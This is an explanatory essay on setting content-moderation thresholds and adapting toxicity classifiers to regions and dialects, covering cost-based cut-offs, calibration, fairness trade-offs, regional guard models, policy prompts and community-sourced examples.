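Whether a higher threshold for Glaswegian posts is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a moderator needs to estimate both harms at least roughly before choosing a threshold.

### From costs to a cut-off

Let *p* be the probability that a message breaks the rules, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless message and C_FN the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Acting is a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

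(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. In the simpler rule, the cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 3/4, or 0.75. If the errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, so anyone who leaves a tool at the usual setting of 0.5 is treating them as equally bad. The ratio is easy to confuse with the cut-off. A tutorial for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, counts a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm and gives the cut-off as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6.

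According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), even rough estimates of how serious each error is are more informative than treating all errors as equally serious, and raters' disagreement can guide those estimates. If raters split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, either verdict is defensible, but if they agree 10–0, the wrong verdict is a clear failure. By that reasoning, removing "voy a coger el autobús" is a worse mistake in Madrid, where almost everyone finds it harmless, than in Buenos Aires, where opinion is divided.

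The rule also needs calibrated scores. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments and compared its scores with the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. On average, only 49% of raters called a comment toxic when the model gave it a 97% chance of being toxic. A platform with a cut-off of 0.75 would remove those comments despite roughly even odds that a rater would call them toxic. Recalibration reduced the average gap between scores and rater shares on ordinary traffic from 33 to 13 percentage points, which is still large.

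Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items and found the same fault, overconfidence, in all of them. A simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of a score's odds by a constant, which the developer chooses using messages with known labels. The best constant ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 to 9.0 for Llama 3.1, so a score of 0.99 would become about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama. The correction changes no decisions at a cut-off of 0.5, but with a cut-off of 0.75, a message that Llama scored at 0.99 would now stay up.

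Half of Hu's items were harmful, far more than on a typical platform. Elkan showed how to correct a score for a different base rate, meaning the share of messages that are harmful. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on a test set that is half harmful, so the odds of harm are 9 to 1. If only 5% of a platform's messages are harmful, multiplying those odds by 5/95 lowers the probability to 32%. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages on the platform each resemble their counterparts in the test set.

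### Warnings, removals and human review

A warning screen harms an innocent author less than removal does, so it can have a lower cut-off. It also prevents less harm, because readers can click through it. Suppose that leaving an abusive post alone does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful removal does 3 and a wrongful warning does 0.3, and that a warning prevents 60% of the harm from an abusive post. If *p* is the probability that a post is abusive, a warning is better than doing nothing when 0.3 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.6 × *p*, which is true when *p* is above 0.33.

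Above 0.75, removal is better than doing nothing, but it is better than a warning only above 0.87. The platform should therefore warn between 0.33 and 0.87 and remove above 0.87. If a platform adds warnings but leaves its removal threshold at 0.75, it will keep removing posts between 0.75 and 0.87 that a warning would have handled better.

A platform can also send uncertain cases to human reviewers. Yadav's example assigns a loss of 5 to a miss, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. Without reviewers, the platform would remove content when the probability of a violation exceeds 0.17. With them, review has the lowest expected loss when that probability is between 0.1 and 0.5, provided that the platform treats the reviewer's decision as correct.

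This method can keep contested posts from reaching human reviewers because, with Yadav's costs, automatically removing a post that divides raters evenly costs about as much as reviewing it. Satire and reclaimed slurs often divide people this way. A platform that wants humans to judge such posts needs a separate way to find them, such as appeals or a list of contested expressions.

### Three reasons for treating regions differently

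Moderators often change a regional threshold when the problem calls for something else.

| What differs | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a score | Of posts scored 0.8, 80% are abusive in one dialect and 50% in another | Recalibrate the scores for the second dialect |
| The local norm | *Coger* is an ordinary verb in Madrid and can be vulgar in Buenos Aires | Collect local labels or change the policy prompt |
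| The costs of error | A wrongful removal does more damage where residents' posts are the main source of news | Choose a new cut-off |

Lowering the threshold is the wrong remedy when a classifier misreads a dialect, and it creates new mistakes. If a classifier trained in Spain gives a crude Argentine remark with *coger* a score of 0.1, lowering the Argentine threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 won't catch the remark but will remove unrelated posts that score 0.6.

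Meta changed its thresholds by region in October 2023, when hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel. *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023), a critique by a digital rights campaigner, reports that Meta's systems normally had to be 80% certain before removing an inflammatory comment, and that the company lowered this to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the occupied Palestinian territory, then to 25% for the Palestinian territory alone. According to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Meta manager said this was because such comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territory.

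If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 80% would imply that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, while 25% would imply that a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal. War might justify this twelvefold change in the ratio because a threat can be more dangerous in wartime, but losing someone's account of an attack can also be more harmful then.

A surge in abuse is a different justification, because when abuse becomes more common, a comment is more likely to be abusive than its old score indicates. But for a comment scored at 25% to have an 80% chance of being abusive, the overall odds that a comment was abusive would have had to rise twelvefold. Labelling a few hundred new comments would have shown whether they had.

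Meta also lowered the threshold of a separate graphic violence classifier for posts in every language from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined one result in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. Meta had removed a video showing dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the Gaza hospital. The Board found that a classifier score determined both the removal and the rejection of the user's appeal, and that no human reviewed either.

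The Board concluded that the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen. It also objected to Meta excluding the restored video from recommendations to adults. A warning that also reduces a post's audience restricts the author more than a warning alone, so it should have a higher threshold.

### One threshold and two dialects

In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 messages in each of two dialects, A and B. In each dialect, 500 messages are abusive, and the system catches 400 of them. It also wrongly flags 380 of the 9,500 harmless messages in dialect A (4%) and 760 of the 9,500 in dialect B (8%). Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 51% in A (400 of 780) and 34% in B (400 of 1,160).

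A higher threshold for B would miss more abuse, and how much more depends on how the scores of harmless and abusive messages in B overlap. The table assumes that the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width.

| Dialect and threshold | Wrongful flags | Abusive messages missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original threshold | 380 | 100 | 51% |
| B, original threshold | 760 | 100 | 34% |
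| B, raised to match A's false-positive rate | 380 | 155 | 48% |
| B, raised to match A's precision | 312 | 171 | 51% |

Matching A's false-positive rate spares 380 harmless messages and misses 55 more abusive ones. This is worthwhile if a miss is less than about seven times as bad as a wrongful flag. Speakers of B still get worse service than speakers of A because the system is worse at telling abuse from harmless speech in their dialect, and only a better classifier can fix that.

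Suppose a wrongful removal does three times as much harm as a miss. Removing every flagged message in A then does 1,240 units of harm (380 × 3 + 100), compared with 500 for doing nothing. The original threshold is therefore too low for removal, even in the dialect that the system handles well, but it may be suitable for a warning.

Real systems should also be compared with leaving everything up. Hu compared models by their total errors, weighted by how bad each type is, and found that OLMo 2 had the lowest total when no more than 5% of content was harmful. It flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. If 5% of messages are harmful and the two errors are equally bad, its total is about 12 per 100 messages, compared with 5 for leaving everything up. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, the totals are 50 for leaving everything up, 36 for OLMo 2 and 22 for a larger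 model, Qwen2.5-32B.

### Why all the error measures can't be equal

A and B had the same base rate, so a good enough classifier could give both dialects the same error rates and the same precision. When base rates differ, this is generally impossible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the measures with a formula, where *b* is the base rate:

false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

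For dialect A, the false-positive rate is 0.05/0.95 × 0.487/0.513 × 0.8, or 4%. If 10% of the messages in another dialect are abusive, and precision is still 51% and the miss rate 20%, the false-positive rate has to be 8.4%. Holding it at 4% with the same miss rate would raise precision to 69%. Dialects with different rates of abuse can match on all three measures only in trivial cases, such as a system that never flags a harmless message or one that catches no abuse.

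Chouldechova studied COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because the software's high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, its error rates had to differ.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. Three conditions can all hold only if groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for harmless cases is the same across groups, and so is the average score for harmful cases. Meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

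More accurate prediction reduces the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that, for scores calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of these kinds of unfairness equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between harmful and harmless cases. Halving the squared error therefore halves the total. In the paper's experiments, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. The total can mislead, though, because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. It is zero for A and B, even though B's speakers are plainly worse off.

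A moderator therefore has to choose which measure matters most for a particular action.

| Measure to keep similar | Whom it mainly protects | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | People who write harmless messages | Removals and account penalties |
| Miss rate | People whom abuse targets | Threats and harassment |
| Precision | People who rely on the flags | Review queues and warning labels |
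| Calibration | Everyone subject to the same cost rule | Setting thresholds from costs |

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel object to requiring equal error rates. A group that writes many borderline messages will have a higher false-positive rate than one that writes few, even under the same standard. Forcing the rates to match can mean removing safer messages from one group while leaving riskier ones from another. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer accurate scores and the same cut-off for everyone, unless errors do more harm to some groups. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against treating equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness.

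Their argument is strong when the scores are accurate, but outsiders' mistaken labels can inflate the apparent base rate for a dialect such as African American English (AAE) and make a biased system look calibrated. A gap in false-positive rates is a good reason to have speakers of the dialect check the labels, and a platform can reasonably attribute the gap to different base rates only after that check.

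### Global, regional, community and personal thresholds

A single global threshold is easy to explain, and users can't avoid it by changing their location setting. If scores are well calibrated, it requires the same strength of evidence against everyone. It is a sensible default for removals, which usually affect readers everywhere, but it can't reflect real differences in the harm that errors cause.

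A regional threshold can reflect those differences, but a phone's location is a poor way to choose which threshold applies. A woman from Madrid who posts about catching a taxi while on holiday in Mexico hasn't changed how she speaks. A Moroccan family in Brussels may write to relatives in Casablanca every day. The language variety users choose in their settings is a better guide than an internet address, and the global threshold can apply when they haven't chosen one.

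Community thresholds suit forums whose members know each other's habits. Newcomers can read the rules before posting, and local moderators can recognise a running joke. But small forums have little data for estimating a filter's error rate. If a filter wrongly flags 5 of 50 harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. A community may also tolerate abuse of outsiders, so the platform needs a minimum standard that no forum can relax.

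Letting readers set their own thresholds works well for warnings, because what offends people varies far more within a country than between country averages. One reader can hide all swearing behind a warning while another sees everything. But personal settings can't replace removal, because hiding a threat from one reader doesn't stop others from reading it and joining in.

A platform can handle mixed audiences more easily if it sets separate thresholds for warnings and removals. In a forum of Spaniards and Argentines, a crude joke can appear behind a warning for readers who want one and without it for the others. Removal affects both groups, so it should depend on the forum's shared rules and the harm to all its readers, not on the writer's dialect or nationality.

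### Guessing a speaker's dialect

A platform could use software to guess each message's dialect and pick a threshold accordingly. In the invented five-score system from the first section, a threshold of 0.8 for the second dialect lowers its false-positive rate from 27% to 17% if every guess is right, or to 19% if one in five is wrong.

Because the software guesses wrong, one in five messages from speakers of the other dialect gets the higher threshold, which raises the miss rate for their messages from 27% to about 33%. Guesses that a message is in the over-flagged dialect are also less reliable when that dialect is in the minority. If 10% of messages are in it and the software is right 80% of the time for both dialects, only 31% of the messages it assigns to the over-flagged dialect belong there. Abusive users could also imitate the dialect to get more lenient treatment.

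A more basic objection is that guessing dialect can amount to profiling people by ethnicity. Labeling a message as AAE means guessing its author's race, even if the developers call the label a language feature. The author hasn't agreed to the guess and may never learn of it, and the platform could later use the label for advertising or give it to the police.

But ignoring group membership can preserve an error against a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of COMPAS scores that ignored gender. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men, so treating them alike overstated the women's risk. Similarly, a filter that ignores dialect can still treat speakers of some dialects unfairly.

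The comparison supports measuring errors by dialect more clearly than it supports labelling every user's dialect. Auditors can test the system on messages from volunteers who state their dialect, then use the results to correct it for everyone. If a platform still needs a dialect setting, it can let users or forums choose one. Automatic guesses about a user's dialect are easier to defend when the platform uses them only to prevent wrongful removals, deletes them immediately and never attaches them to an account. Even then, the platform should tell users about the guesses and let them opt out.

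### When no threshold will work

Changing a threshold helps only if hostile messages tend to score higher than friendly ones. Suppose a filter gives 0.85 to both "he's a good cunt" and a message that uses the same word as an insult. A threshold of 0.8 hides both messages, and a threshold of 0.9 leaves both up. Recalibration can't separate them either, because it gives messages with equal scores the same new score. Adding a sentence about reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy had some of the same problem, because it also lowered the scores of derogatory posts.

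Yadav tested five guard models on 435 comments, many of which had divided human raters. Their AUC ranged from 0.57 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.83 for the smaller version of ShieldGemma. If scores for harmless and abusive messages follow bell curves of equal width, a system that flags 5% of harmless messages catches about 8% of abuse at an AUC of 0.57 and about 38% at 0.83. Guard models are designed to find clear violations, so they may do better on less ambiguous material.

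A model that does well at one threshold won't necessarily do well at another. In the tests described in *Iris Content Guard*, the Iris model and a DeepSeek model identified harmful requests almost equally well when judged by their usual verdicts, with F1 scores of 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag no more than 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to distinguish a probable violation from a certain one.

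Sending the messages a model is unsure about to human reviewers doesn't always solve the problem, because a model can be confident and wrong. Hu calculated what would happen if reviewers took the half of the items that each model was least confident about. On the remaining items, Gemma 2's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo 2 still got 24.7% wrong.

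## Adapting a classifier to a place or dialect

If a filter gives "he's a good cunt" and an insult the same score, no threshold can separate them, so the filter needs local knowledge. A moderator who has collected local ratings can add it in five main ways. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | What it needs | Time to make a change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional word list | A few local speakers | Minutes | Treats a joke or a quotation like an attack |
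| Relabelling and retraining | A thousand or more local posts with good labels | Weeks | Copies the labellers' mistakes |
| Regional guard model | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled texts | Months | Does well mainly on tests that resemble its training data |
| Policy prompt | A written rule and some posts to test it on | Hours | Follows the rule unevenly |
| Retrieval of community examples | A hundred or more examples with explanations | Hours, once the system is running | Misses whatever nobody contributed |

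A platform can combine these methods, for example by using a word list to select posts and then a slower model with a policy prompt to classify them.

### Word lists for each market

Local speakers build a regional list by writing down the expressions that cause trouble, including misspellings and versions in other scripts. They note where each expression is offensive and any harmless meanings it has. The platform decides what should happen when a post matches an entry, and someone reviews the list regularly to add new words and remove those that no longer offend.

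Meta uses lists like this for slurs. It bans slurs worldwide, but the banned words differ by market, and a market can be as large as sub-Saharan Africa. In 2021, the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a South African political post containing the k-word, an apartheid-era slur for Black people that was on Meta's list for that market.

The Board's 2022 decision on reclaimed Arabic words concerned a harder case. An Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture had posted pictures of words used to demean effeminate men, including "zamel" and "foufou". The author wrote in the caption that they had been abused with one of the words and wanted to reclaim them. Meta's rules allowed this, but five moderators reviewed the post in turn and three decided that it broke the rules. Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the case.

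The moderators misjudged how the author used the words, and a word list can't help with that. Their detailed instructions were only in English, so the Board asked Meta to translate them into Arabic. It also asked Meta to explain publicly how it chooses and audits the words for each market, and where it enforces each list. A list could apply to posts written in a region, posts about the region written elsewhere, or everything people there see. Unless Meta explains which, a Moroccan in Brussels can't tell which words are banned for them.

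Word lists are therefore better for finding posts to examine than for deciding what to remove.

### Relabelling and retraining

To retrain a classifier for a dialect, a developer asks speakers of that dialect to label local posts, including harmless ones full of slang, and to correct any biased labels in the old training data. The developer sets aside some of the labeled posts to test the classifier.

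Relabelling thousands of posts is expensive, so researchers have looked for training methods that compensate for bad labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several such methods with relabelling, using the 2018 tweet collection in which tweets in African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labelled "abusive".

An ordinary classifier trained on that collection flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. Discouraging the classifier from relying on dialect reduced the rate only to 16.1%. The most successful method, which trained it on only the hardest third of the tweets to classify, reduced the rate to 13.7%.

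For the relabelling, Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled "toxic" but a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they changed the label. They changed 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets this way, which reduced the false-positive rate to 12.7%. The researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. They warn against using GPT-3 this way in a real system, because its training data probably contained little AAE, and recommend having AAE speakers label the tweets.

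The advantage of relabelling was clearer on tweets by people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white people, a ratio of 1.74. Relabelling lowered the ratio to 1.53, while training on the hardest third raised it to 1.84, even though that training had reduced false positives on AAE. A method that reduces false positives on tweets recognisable as AAE may therefore do little for Black users in general.

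The method that most reduced a classifier's reliance on swear words cut the false-positive rate for tweets containing them from 65% to 44%, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 90%. Some of that loss may not be real, because the test labels had the same biases as the training labels.

In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained one model on several related tasks, including judging whether a post was offensive, intentionally offensive, lewd, aimed at a group, or written by a member of that group. They also trained it to recognise African American English (AAE), hoping this would help it distinguish dialect from abuse.

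A model trained only to detect offensiveness wrongly flagged 37% of inoffensive posts in African American English. Training on all five tasks reduced this to 33%, but adding dialect recognition raised it to 35%. For other inoffensive posts, the rate stayed between 18% and 19%. Most of the gap therefore remained, and dialect recognition helped only models otherwise trained on a single task. Spliethöver and colleagues also kept the original labels, so their method couldn't correct the raters' mistakes.

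In *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025) tested two ways to get more training data. They started with 7,056 tweets. Native speakers helped compile 604 words associated with hate, violence or vulgarity, and the researchers used these to label 3,291 more tweets automatically. They also added 3,200 tweets that contained none of the words and labelled them neutral.

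The additional data raised the vulgarity F1 score of ParsBERT, a small Persian model, from 60 to 72. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms, and the model still missed about a third of the vulgar tweets.

The additional data also led the models to misclassify jokes. Persian speakers often say "die" humorously, for example when complaining that someone put too much sugar in a drink, but the word was on the violence list. After training on the keyword labels, ParsBERT classified such jokes as violent. Llama 3, a larger general-purpose model, did worse on violence and vulgarity with the added tweets.

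Bokaei and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on tweets in other languages and tested it on Persian ones. For vulgarity, Arabic data gave an F1 score of 82, compared with 77 for English. For hate, Indonesian gave 86, Arabic 81 and English 57. The researchers attribute this to cultural similarity, since Indonesian is linguistically very different from Persian. But they used only one dataset per language for hate, and the English one focused more on sexual orientation and ethnicity than on the religious and political hostility common in the Persian tweets. Similar topics may therefore matter as much as cultural similarity.

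Data from a neighbouring country may thus be a better starting point than English data when local labels are scarce. Machine translation was a poor alternative in this study. Translating the Persian training tweets into English lowered the F1 score for vulgarity from 57 to 35.

News is a third source of local knowledge. Chan, Redondo García and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Content Moderation with Culturally-Aware Models*, collected up to 50,000 popular articles from each of ten places, including Kenya, Malaysia and India. They trained a separate model to summarise the news from each place, then used examples labelled by moderators to train all the models to moderate podcasts.

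The American and British models were best at detecting violations in podcasts from their own countries, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.88. But the American model beat the Canadian one on Canadian podcasts, 0.89 to 0.84, probably because it was trained on many more labelled violations. The researchers had enough labelled podcasts to test the method only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, so it remains unproven in the places that most need an alternative to labelled data. News articles also contain little of the slang that people use with friends.

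### Guard models built for a region

A regional guard model applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its developers choose local categories of harm, build a training set around them and usually adapt an existing model. For example, FanarGuard, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is designed to evaluate an AI assistant's answers in Arabic and English (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025). It scores each answer from 1 to 5 for safety and, separately, for how well it fits Arab culture, so an operator can set a threshold for each.

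The researchers drew up a list of sensitive topics, such as polygamy, contraception and blasphemy laws, from answers that users of an Arabic chat service had reported as culturally inappropriate. Language models wrote 22,264 questions on these topics. Other models answered them, sometimes with instructions to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values and sometimes with instructions to reflect Western liberal ones. The researchers added existing safety data and translated the English material into Arabic.

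Four language models then scored each answer for safety and culture. The final safety score was the average of the four, and the final culture score was the lowest. Fatehkia and colleagues then removed many of the high-scoring answers to balance the data, which left 468,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety scores and 434,000 with culture scores.

To test the culture score, two people in Egypt and one in Sudan rated 1,448 answers. The largest version of FanarGuard differed from their average rating by 0.79 points, while each person differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. This comparison favours the model, because an average of three ratings is a steadier target than an average of two, so the similar differences don't establish that the model is as reliable as a human rater. On a measure of how consistently raters separate better answers from worse ones, the people scored 0.64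 and the model 0.54.

The four models that supplied the training scores did worse, with an average error of 0.91 points and a consistency of 0.38. A small model trained on their combined scores therefore agreed with the human raters better than the four models did on average. This is good evidence that language models' labels can be useful for training.

It is weaker evidence that the labels represent what Arabs think. Eriksson and colleagues found that leading language models could barely distinguish Algerian norms from Saudi ones. The four scoring models may have learned a simplified idea of "Arab values" that three raters from neighbouring countries also recognised. Ratings from Lebanon, Morocco and the Gulf would be a much better test. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2026) acknowledge in *Cultural Safety Dataset* that their test set does not represent all Arabic-speaking communities.

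The two scores also overlap, because the instructions for scoring safety required the models to consider Islamic values and mark down answers disrespectful to Arab culture. An operator who ignores the culture score would still apply some of its norms through the safety score.

On safety tests translated into Arabic, FanarGuard averaged an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.83 for a larger version of PolyGuard, so its cultural training doesn't seem to have weakened general safety. None of these tests measures how well it handles friendly swearing in an Arabic dialect.

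TWGuard (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), from the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, relies more on real local text and human labels. It is a version of Llama Guard 3 trained further on 16,267 prompts, mostly from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular Taiwanese forum. Automated tools picked out potentially harmful prompts, and at least two people labelled each one. The team also used a language model to turn harmless prompts into harmful ones, and people checked the results.

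The test used 665 other prompts from the same collection, of which a fifth were harmful.

| | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts missed | 43.6% | 6.0% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| F1 score | 0.676 | 0.965 |

About 69% of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed used a format common on Taiwanese forums, in which the writer presents an opinion as a casual question. In one, the writer asked how many years it would take for homosexuals to die out. Llama Guard also missed a vulgar Taiwanese Hokkien word for sex, written with Chinese characters that represent its sound.

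Qwen3Guard made a different kind of mistake by flagging 21 harmless prompts in its strict mode, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral speech about the war in Ukraine. Chu and colleagues considered this ordinary political discussion in Taiwan, although it could be sensitive in other Mandarin-speaking places. A model trained on a lot of Mandarin can therefore still apply the wrong local norms.

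TWGuard would probably do less well on prompts from other sources than it did in testing, because its training and test prompts came from the same sources. The harmless prompts also came from text that existing tools had rated low in toxicity, so few of them probably contain friendly swearing. Still, the study suggests that a regional team could adapt a classifier with modest resources. A version trained on only 1,078 prompts, half of them harmful, reached an F1 score of 0.956 and flagged 1.7% of harmless prompts. A team could label that many prompts in a few weeks, and Chu and colleagues trained TWGuard on a single graphics processor.

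Singapore's LionGuard 2 needs even less computing power to train, because GovTech, the government's technology agency, uses an existing OpenAI model to convert text into numbers and trains only a small classifier on the result. LionGuard 2 covers English, Chinese, Malay and, to a lesser extent, Tamil, and it outperformed several commercial and open systems across 17 test collections. The original LionGuard of 2024 was trained on 138,000 texts in Singlish, the local variety of English. It beat widely used moderation services by 14% at separating safe texts from unsafe ones, but language models had labelled its training data, as they did for FanarGuard.

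In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to generate training examples for Southeast Asia because native annotators were scarce. They report that the resulting models consistently detected regionally sensitive content better than existing guard models. Agents can cover many cultures quickly, but they may leave out slang that is rare in their own training data. A moderator in Manila should test SEA-Guard on real posts by Filipinos before relying on it.

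### Local rules in a policy prompt

A moderator using a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can change a local rule by editing the policy prompt, without retraining the model. Researchers at Spotify led by Konstantina Palla called this approach "policy-as-prompt" in a 2025 paper of that name, and warned that a prompt's structure and formatting can affect the model's decisions.

The moderator first turns the table of local ratings into rules. A good rule gives the meaning of an expression in each place, the action to take and what to do when the place is unknown. Here is an invented rule for *concha*, which is harmless in Spain but can be vulgar in Argentina:

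In forums set to Spain, a classifier should treat *concha* as an ordinary word, since it means a shell and is also a woman's name. In forums set to Argentina, it should allow the word in those senses. If the writer is only swearing, as in "¡La concha de la lora, perdí el tren!" (a coarse curse about missing a train), it should leave the post up with a strong-language warning. It should remove the post if the word is used to degrade or sexually harass someone. If the forum has no country setting, the classifier should judge from the sentence and the conversation, and if the meaning is still unclear, it should not remove the post because of this word. In every forum, it should remove threats and sexual harassment, whatever the wording.

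The moderator should then test the rule on posts that don't appear in it, including posts about shells, posts about women called Concha, curses and real harassment. Rerunning them with the rule reworded shows whether the model follows the rule's meaning or reacts to particular phrases. If a small change in wording changes many decisions, the rule isn't ready.

Little direct evidence exists on how well such regional rules work. In Chance and Chang's audit, adding definitions of reclaimed slurs to a prompt had only a weak effect. In the Taiwanese test, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 7% of harmless prompts, more than any other system tested. But Chu and colleagues gave it Llama Guard's general policy, so the result doesn't show how well it would work with rules written for Taiwan.

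In another indirect comparison, from the FanarGuard study, four scoring models with written instructions about Arab norms agreed with human raters less well than a small model trained on the four models' scores. Policy prompts may therefore work best for trying out a rule, handling rare expressions and responding to sudden changes in slang. For a common expression, the platform can later train a cheaper classifier on the corrected decisions.

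Cost rises with the number of rules, because the model processes them all again for every post. A platform with 500 local expressions shouldn't put them all in one prompt, but it can use software to find the expressions in each post and add only the relevant rules.

### Examples from the community

Retrieval uses the same principle with examples instead of rules. Community members submit posts and explain why they are offensive or harmless. When a new post arrives, software finds the most similar examples in this collection and adds them to the model's prompt.

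In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried this with Hindus, the largest religious minority in Bangladesh, and the Chakma, its largest Indigenous group. Over a month, 11 people from each community used private Facebook and WhatsApp groups to discuss posts they found insensitive but the majority often considered acceptable. The discussions produced 132 examples with explanations based on scripture, human rights documents and personal experience.

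Mod-Guide gives feedback to a post's writer and can suggest a more respectful version. The researchers tested GPT-4's responses with and without the community's explanations. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where many Chakma live, that they did not know what they were talking about. Without the explanations, GPT-4 did not flag anything in the post as hurtful. With them, it labelled the post dismissive and suggested a discussion instead. A specialist in Indigenous issues considered the second response more accurate.

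The evaluation was small. Two specialists, one from each community, compared answers about ten posts. Another 15 people chose which moderator role, such as teacher or judge, gave the most useful feedback, so their choices don't show whether retrieval helped.

The test posts also came from the collection that the software searched, so it could find the explanation for the very post it was assessing. This would rarely happen on a real platform. The collection contained only posts that participants found insensitive, so the study could not measure how often Mod-Guide criticises harmless ones. Adding friendly and neutral examples would allow such a test, and would probably make the system less likely to treat harmless posts as offensive.

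Even with retrieval, Mod-Guide missed some abuse. In one post about Indigenous women, it flagged a demeaning word for Indigenous people but missed "cdi", a Latin-script abbreviation of a Bengali word for "fuck". A word list could have caught that abbreviation, which is a good reason to use both methods.

The main advantages of retrieval are that people can correct it quickly and see which explanations influenced an answer. The main drawback is that people must keep collecting examples. Das and colleagues sent weekly prompts to keep the discussion going, but some participants still dropped out. A platform that depends on this work should pay for it.

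### Whose local norms the system learns

All five methods can make the majority's or the government's views look like local norms that everyone shares. A list written by the majority may leave out slurs against a minority. A national average hides disagreement, and a policy prompt can enforce an official's preferences within hours.

In Bangladesh, one post mocked people guarding Hindu temples and ended with an offer to help break the idols. Das and colleagues note that the post reflected the majority's religious objection to idol worship, but their Hindu participants found it insensitive. If nine in ten labellers come from the majority, a model trained on the labellers' average opinion could learn to treat such posts as acceptable.

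FanarGuard could similarly suppress disagreement within a culture. Its scoring instructions gave the lowest mark to answers promoting views that conflict with "core cultural or religious values", and its instructions for producing "misaligned" answers described gender equality and freedom of expression as Western values. An argument for equal inheritance might therefore get a low culture score even when an Egyptian woman makes it. Fatehkia and colleagues say they aimed to capture sharp contrasts with Western views and did not try to model differences between Arab communities.

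Government involvement creates another difficulty. It makes sense for Singapore's government to decide how its own chatbots behave. But a newspaper that used LionGuard to moderate readers' comments would be adopting a government agency's definitions of hateful and unsafe speech, including for comments about the government.

A platform can reduce these risks by measuring errors separately for minorities within each region, with extra raters from the smallest groups. Labeling harm and cultural disapproval separately from the start also helps, because the platform can then use harm labels for removals and disapproval labels, at most, for optional warnings.

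Working with a minority doesn't completely remove the problem, because someone still decides whom to invite and which examples to keep. Mod-Guide had eight authors, of whom seven were Bengali and none were Chakma. Chakma participants supplied the examples, but a platform that wanted their norms to guide its decisions would also need Chakma people to help choose the test posts and approve the final rules.

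## Deciding what to do about blasphemy

A moderator can use a table of local ratings to see how many people in Buenos Aires mind the word *coger*. A similar table for blasphemy would be much less useful, even if the raters came from the right place and religion.

People who dislike swearing mostly dislike hearing it, so a filter resolves most of their complaint. A believer who objects to an obscene drawing of a prophet usually objects to its existence, because they believe it wrongs the prophet. Hiding the drawing from that believer doesn't resolve the complaint.

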